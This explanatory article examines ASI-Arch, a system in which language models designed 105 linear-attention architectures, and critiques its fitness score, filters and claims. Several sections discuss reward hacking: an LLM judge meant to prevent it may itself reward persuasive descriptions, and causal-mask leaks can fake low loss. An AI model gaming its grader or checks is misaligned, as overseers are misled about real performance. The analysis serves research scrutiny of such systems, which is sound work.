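# ASI-Arch and its 105 neural architectures designed by AI

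## What is linear attention, and what was ASI-Arch asked to improve?

ASI-Arch is a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which language models propose changes to a neural network's design, write the code, train the network and use the results to make the next proposal. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a less computationally demanding substitute for the attention mechanism in most language models, and produced 105 designs that beat the human-made baselines its developers had chosen. The best one's average test score was 0.97 percentage points higher than that of DeltaNet, the design the search started from. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

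These figures come from *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who first posted the result in July 2025 and rewrote the paper in October 2026. News reports such as *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026) appeared after the rewrite, more than a year after the search.

### Models, loss and benchmarks

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Its architecture specifies which operations it performs and how they connect. Its parameters are the numbers inside those operations, which start out random and are adjusted by training. ASI-Arch changed the architecture, and ordinary training then set the parameters from scratch for each new one.

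The networks here are language models. Given a stretch of text, they output a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and the loss would be zero if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1. Training loss is the loss on the training text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, usually measured on text outside the training set. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 17 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 17.

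Both measures depend heavily on model size. Xu and colleagues trained each of two sizes of DeltaNet on a billion tokens. The final training loss was 4.57 with 20 million parameters and 3.51 with 340 million, equivalent to perplexities of about 97 and 33.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions. Most of the ones discussed here are multiple choice, on subjects like everyday physics and school science. The scoring program computes the probability the model assigns to each option, rather than having the model write out an answer, and counts the question as correct if the right option is the most probable. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, so blind guessing scores about 50 on a test with two options and 25 on a test with four. With 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet scored 73.12 on PIQA (everyday physics, two options), 55.88 on WinoGrande (which of two nouns a sentence refers to)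 and 40.61 on the harder half of ARC (science exam questions, mostly with four options).

The headline figures are averages over 14 such accuracies. DeltaNet averages 51.04, Mamba2 51.38 and the best design from ASI-Arch 52.01. A "point" means one percentage point of accuracy.

### Why ordinary attention gets expensive

Most language models are transformers, whose defining operation is attention, which lets each token use information from the tokens before it. For the token at position t, the model computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, called the query qₜ, the key kₜ and the value vₜ. The value is the content that later tokens can retrieve, the key is the label it is stored under, and the query is the label the current token looks up.

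The lookup works by comparison. The model multiplies the query with an earlier key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum, written kᵢᵀqₜ, is large when key and query point the same way. A function called softmax then turns all these sums into positive weights that add up to one, and the output oₜ is the weighted average of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(kᵢᵀqₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼᵀqₜ), where i and j run from 1 to t.

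The token at position 1 needs one comparison, the token at position 2 needs two, and so on, so a text of T tokens needs T(T+1)/2 comparisons. That is 500,500 for a thousand tokens and 2,001,000 for two thousand, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. A million tokens require some 500 billion comparisons. These counts are for a single attention head, one of several copies of the operation that run side by side in every layer. When the model generates text, it can keep the old keys and values in a cache instead of recomputing them. But the cache grows with the text, and every new query still has to go through all of it, as Dborin (2026) points out in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*.

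### A memory of fixed size

Softmax is the obstacle to anything cheaper. Its denominator mixes the current query with every past key, so the model cannot add anything up before the query arrives. Without softmax the weight is simply kᵢᵀqₜ, and the sum allows a rearrangement, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, lay out:

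oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix in which each cell holds one entry of the value times one entry of the key. The sum of these matrices, S, does not involve the query, so the model can keep S as a running total, adding one matrix per token and discarding the old keys and values. The millionth token takes as much computation as the tenth. Total computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is why the method is called "linear" attention.

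Kimi K3, a large Chinese model of July 2026, keeps one 128-by-128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, in each linear attention head, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary cache for a head of the same dimensions stores 256 numbers per token (128 for the key, 128 for the value), so it reaches that size after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the cache holds 256 million numbers, while the matrix still holds 16,384.

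However, S cannot hold everything. It can keep values fully separate only if their keys are at right angles to each other, and keys with 128 entries allow at most 128 such directions. In longer texts, some keys inevitably overlap, so a query returns the right value mixed with parts of others. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, call the use of this fixed-size memory the field's central modelling challenge. Much of the progress so far has come from better rules for what to erase from it.

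Updating S one token at a time is also slow on graphics processors, which need to run many operations at once. Implementations therefore split the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, process each chunk in parallel using the quadratic method, and carry S only from one chunk to the next. Plain linear attention fits this scheme easily. Schlag and colleagues proposed DeltaNet in 2021, but its update rule didn't fit until Yang and colleagues found a parallel form in 2024, which made DeltaNet practical to train at the scale of ordinary language models.

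### Four ways to update the memory

The relevant designs all read the memory in the same way, oₜ = Sₜqₜ, but differ in how they compute the new memory Sₜ from the old memory Sₜ₋₁. The table uses the common notation from *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), with plain letters in place of Greek ones. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The decay aₜ is the share of the old memory kept at each step, and bₜ is the writing strength. The model computes both from each token as numbers between 0 and 1.

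A toy example shows the difference. Values are single numbers and there are two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the memory is a pair of numbers. Suppose it holds 3 under the first key and 7 under the second, and the next value in the text is 5, under the first key. The last column uses a = 0.5 and b = 1 wherever a rule includes them.

| Design | Update | Memory (3, 7) after the write |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | (8, 7) |
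| Mamba2 | Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | (6.5, 3.5) |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ | (5, 7) |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ | (5, 3.5) |

Plain linear attention only ever adds. A query for the first key now returns 8, which is neither the old value nor the new one. Mamba2 shrinks the whole memory before it writes, so the stale 3 counts for less, but the 7 that nobody wanted to touch shrinks with it. (Mamba2 comes out of a separate line of work on state-space models, but its update fits the same form.)

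DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which removes what sits under a key before it writes. The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value currently in store, here 3. With b = 1 the rule subtracts all of it and puts 5 in its place, and the 7 stays as it was. With b = 0 nothing changes, and with b = 0.5 the first number would become 4, halfway between old and new. Another way to write the same update explains the name:

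Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − bₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference, or delta, between the stored value and the value that should be there. The update is also exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on the memory's squared error. The erasure is exact because DeltaNet scales every key to length one. Real keys overlap more than the two in the example, so writing a value under one key also changes the values stored under similar keys.

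DeltaNet has no quick way to clear its memory. It edits one key at a time, so old contents remain when a text changes subject. Gated DeltaNet adds Mamba2's decay to the delta rule. The decay acts as a gate, a component that scales a signal up or down depending on the input. When the decay factor a is near 1, the design behaves like DeltaNet, and when it is near 0, the design erases almost all of the memory.

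Yang and colleagues tested this account of the two weaknesses by having models with 1.3 billion parameters recall one item from a long text, and the results fit it closely. When the surrounding text was repetitive filler, there was little to store, so fading could only hurt. At about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet answered 98.8% correctly, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba2 30.4%. When the surrounding text was real essays, the memory filled up. At 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored only 18.6%, against 56.2% for Mamba2 and 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. On their common-sense benchmarks, after training on 100 billion tokens, DeltaNet averaged 52.14, Mamba2 54.89 and Gated DeltaNet 55.32. The gap of 2.75 points between DeltaNet and Mamba2 was far wider than the 0.34 in the ASI-Arch comparison, which used other tests and 15 billion training tokens.

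Ideas that ASI-Arch found on DeltaNet were also applied to two other human designs, GLA (gated linear attention) and HGRN2. GLA replaces the single decay number with a separate one for each entry of the key, so some columns of the memory fade faster than others. HGRN2 does the same but ties the key to the decay, so the columns that fade most also take in the most new content.

### Who wants better linear attention

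The common-sense scores don't measure how well a model retrieves facts from a text, which is what linear attention does worst. When Yang and colleagues had models pull facts out of real documents, an ordinary transformer averaged 37.0, Gated DeltaNet 30.6 and DeltaNet 26.2. Mixtures did best, and one that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over a window of recent tokens reached 39.0.

Several of the large open models of 2026 are mixtures of this kind. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February, has 60 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race* (2026). The later Qwen3.8-27B has the same proportion, with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers out of 64, according to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* (2026). Kimi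 K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens at once. Kimi (2026) built it on Kimi Delta Attention, a descendant of Gated DeltaNet with a finer-grained decay. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that three in four of its layers are of this type. The Russian company Yandex combined the same mechanism with full attention in a model described by its Alice AI Team (2026) in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*.

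*Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reported that a mixture of this type needed up to 75% less cache than full attention and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of one million tokens, while scoring higher on the tasks in the comparison. A layer that is cheaper to run and works slightly better is worth having when a company runs it for millions of users. The linear layers may also influence what the model retrieves. In the mixtures that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines, the softmax layers perform the lookup, but the linear layers help build the query.

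Methods other than linear attention can also reduce computation and memory use. DeepSeek V4-Pro compresses tokens and attends to only some of them. At a million tokens, this reduces computation to 27% and the cache to 10% of what its predecessor needed, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

### The task

Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch the working code of a DeltaNet layer and instructed it to write a better one. Besides applying the update rule, such a layer computes the queries, keys and values, blends each of them with its neighbours over a span of four tokens (a short convolution), and rescales the results. The system was free to rework any of this or add new parts. Its instructions were to make bold changes, "not just tweaks".

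ASI-Arch also had to work within fixed limits. The layer's computation had to grow less than quadratically with the length of the text, which rules out full softmax attention. The layer had to process text in chunks, for speed. No token could receive information from later tokens, since a model with access to the next token doesn't have to predict it, which makes its loss meaningless. The width of the network, the number of heads, and the form of the layer's inputs and outputs had to stay the same so that each new layer would fit into the old network. DeltaNet was the main baseline and Gated DeltaNet the second. Both predate the search, so ASI-Arch started from a design that people had already improved, and people have since improved it further with Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2.

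Automated network design is an old idea. In neural architecture search, people define a search space, which is a set of building blocks and rules for combining them. An algorithm then tries combinations, measures or estimates how well each one works, and keeps the best. *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* observes that existing methods assume somebody has already designed a good search space of limited size. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) uses only two operations, softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet, and a learned score picks between them for each chunk of text. Choosing between two operations in each of 24 layers would allow almost 17 million networks, but none could contain a third operation.

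Xu and colleagues present ASI-Arch as a break with this tradition, because a system that writes code can define operations that nobody put on a list. The claim is fair for the inside of the layer, but people had fixed nearly everything outside it. ASI-Arch could not have proposed the arrangement used in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, with full attention in every fourth layer, without breaking its instructions.

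## How does ASI-Arch run an experiment, from idea to lesson?

Each experiment turns an existing design into a new one. A module called the Researcher proposes a change and writes the code, the Engineer trains and tests the new network, and the Analyzer writes up what the result means. A fourth module, Cognition, supplies ideas from published research. A shared database stores the outcome for later experiments to build on. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the ASI-Arch paper, describes each step and includes most of the prompts.

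The modules are general-purpose language models with different instructions and tools. Two OpenAI models from April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1, did nearly all the work:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Propose a design and write its code | o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| Compare the idea with earlier ones | GPT-4.1 |
| Check the code and repair it | o3 |
| Start the training, test and debug | GPT-4.1 |
| Analyse the result | o3 |
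| Grade the quality of the design | not named in the paper |

o3 works through a problem at length before it answers, while GPT-4.1 is faster. Liu and colleagues used both for the design step, partly to save time and partly to get more varied proposals.

### Choosing what to build on

ASI-Arch ranks finished designs by a fitness score and keeps the best 50 in a candidate pool. For each new experiment, it draws one design at random from the top 10 as the parent, whose code the Researcher will modify. It also draws four designs from ranks 11 to 50 as references, which serve only as examples. The Researcher receives nothing else from the earlier experiments.

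Each of the five records contains a motivation (a written explanation of the idea), the code, the results, an analysis and notes from the literature. Another language model summarizes the prose to keep the input short. It writes new summaries for every experiment, and ASI-Arch doesn't keep them, so the summary of the same record differs slightly each time. Liu and colleagues expected this to encourage more varied designs, but they did not test the parts of the system separately.

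Suppose the parent did badly on tests that depend on neighbouring words, and one of the references has a component that mixes nearby tokens. The Researcher might add a branch that averages each token with its neighbours, plus a gate that controls how much of this average goes into the layer's output.

### Writing the idea and the code

The same agent comes up with the idea and writes the program. Liu and colleagues argue that splitting the job loses information, because a second model working only from a short description would fill the gaps in its own way, and the trained network would no longer match the proposal.

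The ASI-Arch paper describes the motivation as coming first and the code second, but the prompt it prints requires the Researcher to read the existing code, save a modified version and only then explain the change. The motivation is therefore at least partly an explanation after the fact. This matters for later steps, because the novelty check compares motivations and the Analyzer judges the results against them.

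The prompt also requires each new layer to stay within the task's fixed limits. The layer must use chunked computation and keep the same width, number of heads, inputs and outputs as before. Its computation must grow sub-quadratically with the length of the text, and the prompt sets the exact limit at N log N for N tokens. The prompt adds that the layer must keep the class name DeltaNet so it can replace the old layer in the surrounding code.

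Some smaller rules prevent crashes. The code must work with any batch size, the number of texts the network processes at once. The configuration file stays the same throughout the search, so any new setting needs a default value in the layer's own code, and new features must be on by default.

None of these rules limits the number of parameters. In the example, the new gate adds parameters, so the child is somewhat larger than its parent even though its width and number of heads are the same.

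### Two checks before training

ASI-Arch first checks whether the idea is new. It converts the motivation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the five most similar motivations in the database. GPT-4.1 then decides whether the new idea is really different or just a variation. If it is a variation, the Researcher has to try again with a new prompt. To steer the Researcher toward less familiar ideas, this prompt suggests borrowing from signal processing, physics, neuroscience or topology, and forbids names that reuse terms from the repeated idea.

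But the check compares descriptions, not programs, so two nearly identical layers can pass if their motivations differ in emphasis. The published designs include FusionGate-X, FusionGateX, FusionGate-XL and FusionGate-XR, which suggests that some very similar ones passed.

The second check is a code review by o3. Its prompt prescribes a fixed order:

1. Does the mask work? During training, the network processes a whole text at once while predicting every next token in it. The mask is the part of the code that blocks information from later positions.
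2. Does any operation have quadratic cost, perhaps hidden inside a step that looks linear?
3. Does the layer really work in chunks?
4. Does the code contain fixed sizes that would fail with another batch or text length?
5. Is the idea mathematically plausible?

The prompt is strict on the first four and lenient on the last. It instructs the checker to ignore coding style and whether an approach is standard, so that the review removes errors but keeps unusual ideas. The checker may rewrite faulty code itself, as long as it preserves the idea.

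A mask error is easy to make, for example in the averaging branch. The simplest version averages over a whole chunk of, say, 64 tokens, so the output at position 10 includes a little of tokens 11 to 64. But the network is supposed to predict token 11 from that output. The correct version averages only over positions up to 10. Both versions run without an error message, and the faulty one gets a better loss.

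### Training, debugging and stopping

The Engineer then trains a small version of the network, with 8 layers, a width of 256 and about 20 million parameters. Training runs for 2,000 steps, each on 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 1.05 billion tokens. DeltaNet's loss on this schedule starts at 10.88, close to the 10.82 it would have if it gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. After training, the network answers up to 500 questions from each benchmark.

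New code often crashes. When it does, GPT-4.1 receives the last few hundred lines of the error log along with the motivation for the design. It has to make the smallest change that fixes the problem and is not allowed to redesign the layer. The cycle repeats until training succeeds. Liu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that discarded any program that failed an automatic code check. Repairing the code makes sense, because a mismatch between the sizes of two matrices is not evidence against the idea behind the design.

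A monitor also follows the training log and stops a run that is far too slow, for instance one that takes two or three times as long as comparable designs. The Engineer treats this as another bug to fix. The test is coarse, so a design that is only moderately slower than DeltaNet can pass. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group that retells this search, acknowledges that the system designs layers but doesn't write the optimised low-level code (kernels) that makes such layers fast on graphics processors. Its designs are not guaranteed to be as fast as the best human ones after full optimisation. Liu and colleagues give no speed comparison, so the designs are efficient only in the sense that the computation they need grows slowly with the length of the text.

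The monitor also stops a run if the loss is suspiciously low, and ASI-Arch discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline. For DeltaNet's final loss of 4.57, the cutoff is about 4.12, which corresponds to a perplexity of 61 instead of 97. Legitimate improvements at this scale are much smaller. Gated DeltaNet, a real advance by human researchers, ends only 0.16% below DeltaNet. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet, which has one of the lowest losses among the published AI designs, ends 5.9% below. If a design leaks the next token to the network, the loss can fall towards zero, so leakage is a far more likely explanation for a very large gain than a brilliant design.

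The rule would reject a true breakthrough. It would also accept a design with a slight leak, because a faulty design with a loss 5% below the baseline looks just like a good one. The chunk average in the example would be such a leak if the gate let only a little of it through. *ASI-Evolve* reports further causality tests on designs that reached later stages. Such a test usually changes a token late in the text and checks whether any earlier output changes, which exposes even a small leak.

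### The fitness score

The fitness score decides which designs enter the pool and become parents. It is the average of three terms:

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge grade], with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gains are improvements over DeltaNet. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The judge is a separate language model that grades the design from 1 to 10, and ASI-Arch rescales the grade to between 0 and 1.

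DeltaNet has no gain over itself, so its first two terms are both σ(0) = 0.5. Liu and colleagues fixed its grade at 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which normalizes to (5 − 1)/9, or about 0.44. Its fitness is therefore (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3, or about 0.48.

Because of the sigmoid, each further gain adds less to the score. The sigmoid is 0.50 at 0, 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.95 at 3, so the first unit of improvement adds 0.23, the second 0.15 and the third 0.07. No gain can push a term above 1. A design with poor benchmark results therefore can't reach the top of the pool on a very low loss alone, and neither can one whose low loss comes from a leak that the 10% rule missed.

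Liu and colleagues also want the sigmoid to amplify small improvements. Whether it does depends on the units of x, which they don't specify. If a gain of 1% enters the formula as 0.01, even the largest permitted gain of 10% raises a term only from 0.50 to 0.52. If it enters as 1, a gain of 3% raises the term to 0.95. The units matter for gains as small as Gated DeltaNet's. At 20 million parameters, its loss is 0.16% better than DeltaNet's and its average benchmark score is about 1% better. Liu and colleagues fixed its grade at 10.

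| Design | Loss term | Benchmark term | Judge term | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1% entered as 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1% entered as 1 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Almost all of Gated DeltaNet's advantage comes from the judge's grade in the first version, and about two thirds does in the second. Whatever the units, raising the grade from 5 to 10 adds 0.19 to the fitness, while the best possible loss adds at most 0.17. The formula combines two measurements with the judge's opinion, and the opinion can count for more than either measurement.

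The benchmark term is also less informative than loss for models this small. On seven multiple-choice tests, the small DeltaNet averages 36.2%, while blind guessing would average about 36.9%, given the number of options in each test. With 500 questions per test, luck typically shifts the average by around 0.8 points, about twice Gated DeltaNet's advantage of 0.37 points. Loss is more informative because it averages over a very large number of predictions.

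### Why use a language model as a judge?

Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They believe that a search guided only by loss and benchmarks inevitably leads to it. The judge is meant to stand in for a human expert, who would notice when a design is needlessly complicated or merely repeats a known trick. It considers complexity, computational efficiency and novelty along with the measured results. *ASI-Evolve* describes the judge's grade as the part of the score that penalizes designs requiring a lot of compute, since neither of the other terms accounts for it.

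The judge may reward a good description instead of a good design. *asi arch does this hold up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and adds that the paper has no data on how well the grades are calibrated or whether different judges would agree. The forum's moderators marked the post as insufficient quality, but it is right on this question. To grade novelty, the judge needs some account of what is new, and the Researcher's explanations are full of claims about novelty. The Researcher is prompted for a "breakthrough" design and a comprehensive explanation of the innovations.

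Studies of language-model judges in other settings give reason for concern. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording swayed all 14 judges it tested on maths problems, and that they often gave inflated marks to wrong solutions. According to the literature review in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), studies of wordiness have identified text length as a dominant source of distortion in judges' marks. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sums up evidence that language models unfairly favour their own output, and perhaps any text they find easy to predict. If ASI-Arch's unnamed judge was o3 or GPT-4.1, it was grading work by the same model.

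More detailed reasons from the judge would not necessarily expose such biases. In *The Silent Judge*, Mariorivad and Rohban (2025) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better one. Both models systematically preferred answers labelled new to answers labelled old, but their explanations cited the quality of the content and almost never mentioned the label. Liu and colleagues raised the judge's temperature, which makes its output more random, to get more detailed justifications. They present this as a way to make the grades consistent, but more randomness would normally make them less consistent.

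These studies used text answers, while ASI-Arch's judge also receives measured results, which should make it harder to mislead. But performance then counts twice, once directly and once through the judge's grade. Also, Gated DeltaNet already has a 10, the top grade, so a design that improves on it can't get a higher one.

The search keeps designs with high fitness and uses them as parents and examples. If a certain style of explanation gets better grades from the judge, that style will spread through the pool along with the designs, even without any deliberate attempt to persuade the judge. The judge's grade then becomes another score open to the kind of reward hacking it was supposed to prevent.

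The damage is limited because the judge can't change the measurements. To qualify for training at a larger size, a design had to beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. A flattering description could steer the search towards fashionable ideas and waste experiments on them, but it couldn't raise a finalist's test scores. The size of this effect on the search is unknown because Liu and colleagues never ran the search without the judge. In the general system of *ASI-Evolve*, the judge is optional.

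### Writing down the lesson

After scoring, o3 acts as the Analyzer. It receives the design's code, motivation and full results, the baselines' results, and the records of the design's parent and of siblings that came from the same parent. Comparing the design with these relatives substitutes for an ablation study, which would take more compute because researchers remove one component at a time and retrain the network to see what each contributes. If the parent lacks the averaging branch and a sibling has the branch but no gate, the differences between the three results may show which part helped.

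A real ablation, however, changes one thing at a time. The Researcher's instructions call for bold changes, so a child may differ from its parent in several ways at once, and each design gets only one training run. The Analyzer also has to explain results that may be accidental. Its prompt includes the baselines' scores, in which the small DeltaNet gets 50.4% on WinoGrande and the small Gated DeltaNet 45.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and with 500 questions each, luck could easily produce a gap this large. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet scores higher, 58.01 to 55.88. Yet the prompt requires the Analyzer to give the "precise mechanisms" behind every improvement and decline, and to describe abilities instead of reporting raw numbers, as in "commonsense reasoning improved significantly". A later Researcher can't tell from such wording how small or uncertain the difference was, although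 the results are in the same record.

The Analyzer is instructed to give evidence for every claim and be honest about failures. It also has the training loss at 21 points during the run, which is steadier than the benchmark scores. Some of its lessons are probably sound, but the paper doesn't test them. One test would be to have the Analyzer predict the effect of a change before training.

### Finding a relevant idea in the literature

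The analysis ends with the design's shortcomings, which ASI-Arch uses as a search query. It compares the query with the cognition base, about 150 notes on some 100 papers about linear attention and related methods. Another language model wrote the notes before the experiments began, one to three per paper. Each note describes the problem the paper addressed, its solution, and the state of the field at the time.

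Papers and test results use different vocabularies, which makes it harder to match a weakness to a solution. A paper might claim better handling of long-range context, while the Analyzer has a list of benchmark scores. The note-writing prompt therefore requires each note to include how its method should affect the tests that ASI-Arch uses. For example, a note on a method that improves long-range context might predict higher scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. An analysis that mentions weak LAMBADA results will then have an embedding close to that note's.

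Some of the tests are too hard for small networks, so low scores on them reflect the size of the network and are almost no help in judging its design. In the published baseline scores, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet each get 0.2% on LAMBADA and zero on FDA, a test of information extraction.

ASI-Arch stores the three closest notes with the experiment's record. Because the experiment is over, the notes help only if a later one draws this design as its parent or as a reference. With five records of three notes each, the Researcher can receive up to 15 notes, all chosen because they matched problems in the designs it is given. In the example, if the averaging branch improved the loss but the Analyzer found that the layer still lost track of earlier text, the record might include a note on slower memory decay. The next Researcher could then combine the averaging branch with slower decay.

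### When new designs enter the pool

ASI-Arch runs many experiments at the same time, and they share one database. If the pool changed after every result, an early success could quickly become the ancestor of every later design. ASI-Arch therefore keeps the pool fixed for the first 200 experiments, a cold start in which none of them builds on another. After that, it updates the pool after every 50 new entries.

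At that rate, 1,773 experiments allow for a little over 30 updates. A lesson from the first experiment in a batch can't influence the other 49, so knowledge accumulates more slowly than one would expect from the number of experiments. The delay helps the Analyzer, though, because all fifty experiments draw on the same ten possible parents. Each parent has five children per batch on average, so a new design usually has siblings for comparison.

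## How did 1,773 experiments become 105 architectures?

The search produced 1,773 small trained networks. ASI-Arch's developers narrowed these down in steps, testing fewer designs at larger sizes each time. The two versions of their paper, posted on 24 July 2025 and 8 October 2026, agree on the first two steps but differ on the rest.

| Step | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Designs trained at 20 million parameters | 1,773 | 1,773 |
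| Better than DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Retrained at 340 million parameters | about 400 | about 150 |
| Called state of the art | 106 | 105 |
| Finalists | 5, at 340 million | 5, at 1.3 billion |

In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues put the first stage at about 10,000 GPU hours, or five or six hours per design. The retraining took another 10,000, or about 25 hours for each of 400 models. These two stages add up to the 20,000 hours in the paper's abstract, so that figure leaves out the longer training of the finalists and the cost of running o3 and GPT-4.1.

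The largest reduction came between the second and third steps, and it had little to do with performance. Before retraining, Liu and colleagues removed designs with excessive complexity or too many parameters, but they didn't say what limits they used. By their count, about 950 designs that had beaten DeltaNet were never tested at the larger size. The 2026 count is about 1,200. Some of these designs may have been better than the ones that were retrained.

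### How hard was the first filter?

Seventy-six percent of designs passed the first filter, a high share for a search whose instructions called for bold changes. One reason is that the benchmark half of the filter was very easy to pass.

The small DeltaNet gets 16.8% on ARC-Challenge, the harder half of ARC, or 84 of 500 questions. Guessing among four options would get about 125, and chance would normally move that by only about ten questions either way, so bad luck can't explain the shortfall. The network probably does worse than guessing because the test's makers kept only questions that simple methods based on word statistics got wrong. A network with 20 million parameters has learned little besides word statistics, so it tends to pick the wrong options too. Gated DeltaNet also scores 16.8%. On this test, a higher score at 20 million parameters may just mean that a network's choices are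 closer to random.

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, has a similar problem. DeltaNet scores 36.4% and Gated DeltaNet 37.0%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. About 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a network that always answered "no" would score about 38%. Both baselines probably do something close to that. A new design that always answered "yes" would gain about 24 points on BoolQ, and so about 3.5 points on the average of the seven multiple-choice tests, without any improvement in reading comprehension.

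DeltaNet's average score across all seven tests is slightly below the score expected from random guessing, so a program that guessed at random would beat it about four times in five. If the filter used this average, as the published results do, the half of the filter based on benchmark scores rejected very few of the architectures it should have.

The loss is a much better test, because a network can't lower it by guessing. Liu and colleagues take the figure from only the final training step, but that step covers about half a million tokens. Most of the designs they published beat DeltaNet's small-scale loss by a wide margin. The first filter therefore mainly tested whether a design could learn to predict text faster than DeltaNet at a very small size.

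### What "state of the art" means here

In the 2026 version, a design counts as state of the art if it outperforms DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, after training on one billion tokens in the developers' own setup. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, the best result anyone has achieved.

The standard also differed slightly between papers. In *ASI-Evolve*, their later paper about a more general system, Xu and colleagues say the same 105 designs surpassed DeltaNet, the weaker of the two baselines at this size. The published numbers still meet the stricter standard. At 340 million parameters, every AI design in the 2025 table beats Gated DeltaNet on both loss and average score, with score leads ranging from 0.27 to 2.48 points.

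This test did not include Mamba2, which Liu and colleagues compared only with the five finalists. Later human designs are missing because they did not exist in July 2025, though they did by the time of the rewrite. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet with two of their successors, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, in a common setup. It covers loss, training speed, sensitivity to the choice of optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and behaviour on longer texts. A claim to be state of the art in late 2026 would need a comparison of that kind.

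One billion tokens is also very little training for a network of this size. It comes to about three tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is around 20. The test therefore favours designs that learn quickly at the start, which may not be the ones that perform best after longer training.

It also isn't clear that the compared networks were the same size. Liu and colleagues match the retrained models to DeltaNet's configuration at 340 million parameters, but elsewhere in the paper they give the size for this stage as 400 million. They also plot the designs' parameter counts during the search, and most fall between 400 and 600 million. The search used models of about 20 million parameters, so these counts presumably refer to the designs in their larger configuration. If so, most proposals were 18% to 76% larger than DeltaNet. The cut for excessive size must have removed the largest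 designs, but the table of results doesn't list parameter counts, so extra parameters may account for some of the lead.

### Do small networks predict larger ones?

The whole strategy depends on the cheap test saying something about the expensive one. Liu and colleagues start from the principle that a truly superior design should show its advantage in different settings. Their table gives the loss and the seven-test average at both sizes, which makes it possible to check. These are the two baselines and some of the more instructive designs:

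| Design | Loss, 20 million | Score, 20 million | Loss, 340 million | Score, 340 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 4.5749 | 36.23 | 3.5055 | 41.16 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 4.5678 | 36.60 | 3.4768 | 42.10 |
| HyenaMAFR | 4.3518 | 40.69 | 3.4283 | 43.38 |
| OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter | 4.3917 | 37.03 | 3.4046 | 44.58 |
| FusionFeedback-MixNormNet | 4.3071 | 37.26 | 3.4452 | 43.67 |
| HybridGateFlow | 4.3653 | 36.63 | 3.3998 | 43.78 |

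HyenaMAFR has the best score of all the small networks, almost 4.5 points above DeltaNet, but it ranks 63rd out of 100 designs at 340 million parameters. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter has the best score at that larger size, but about two thirds of the designs outscored it at the small size.

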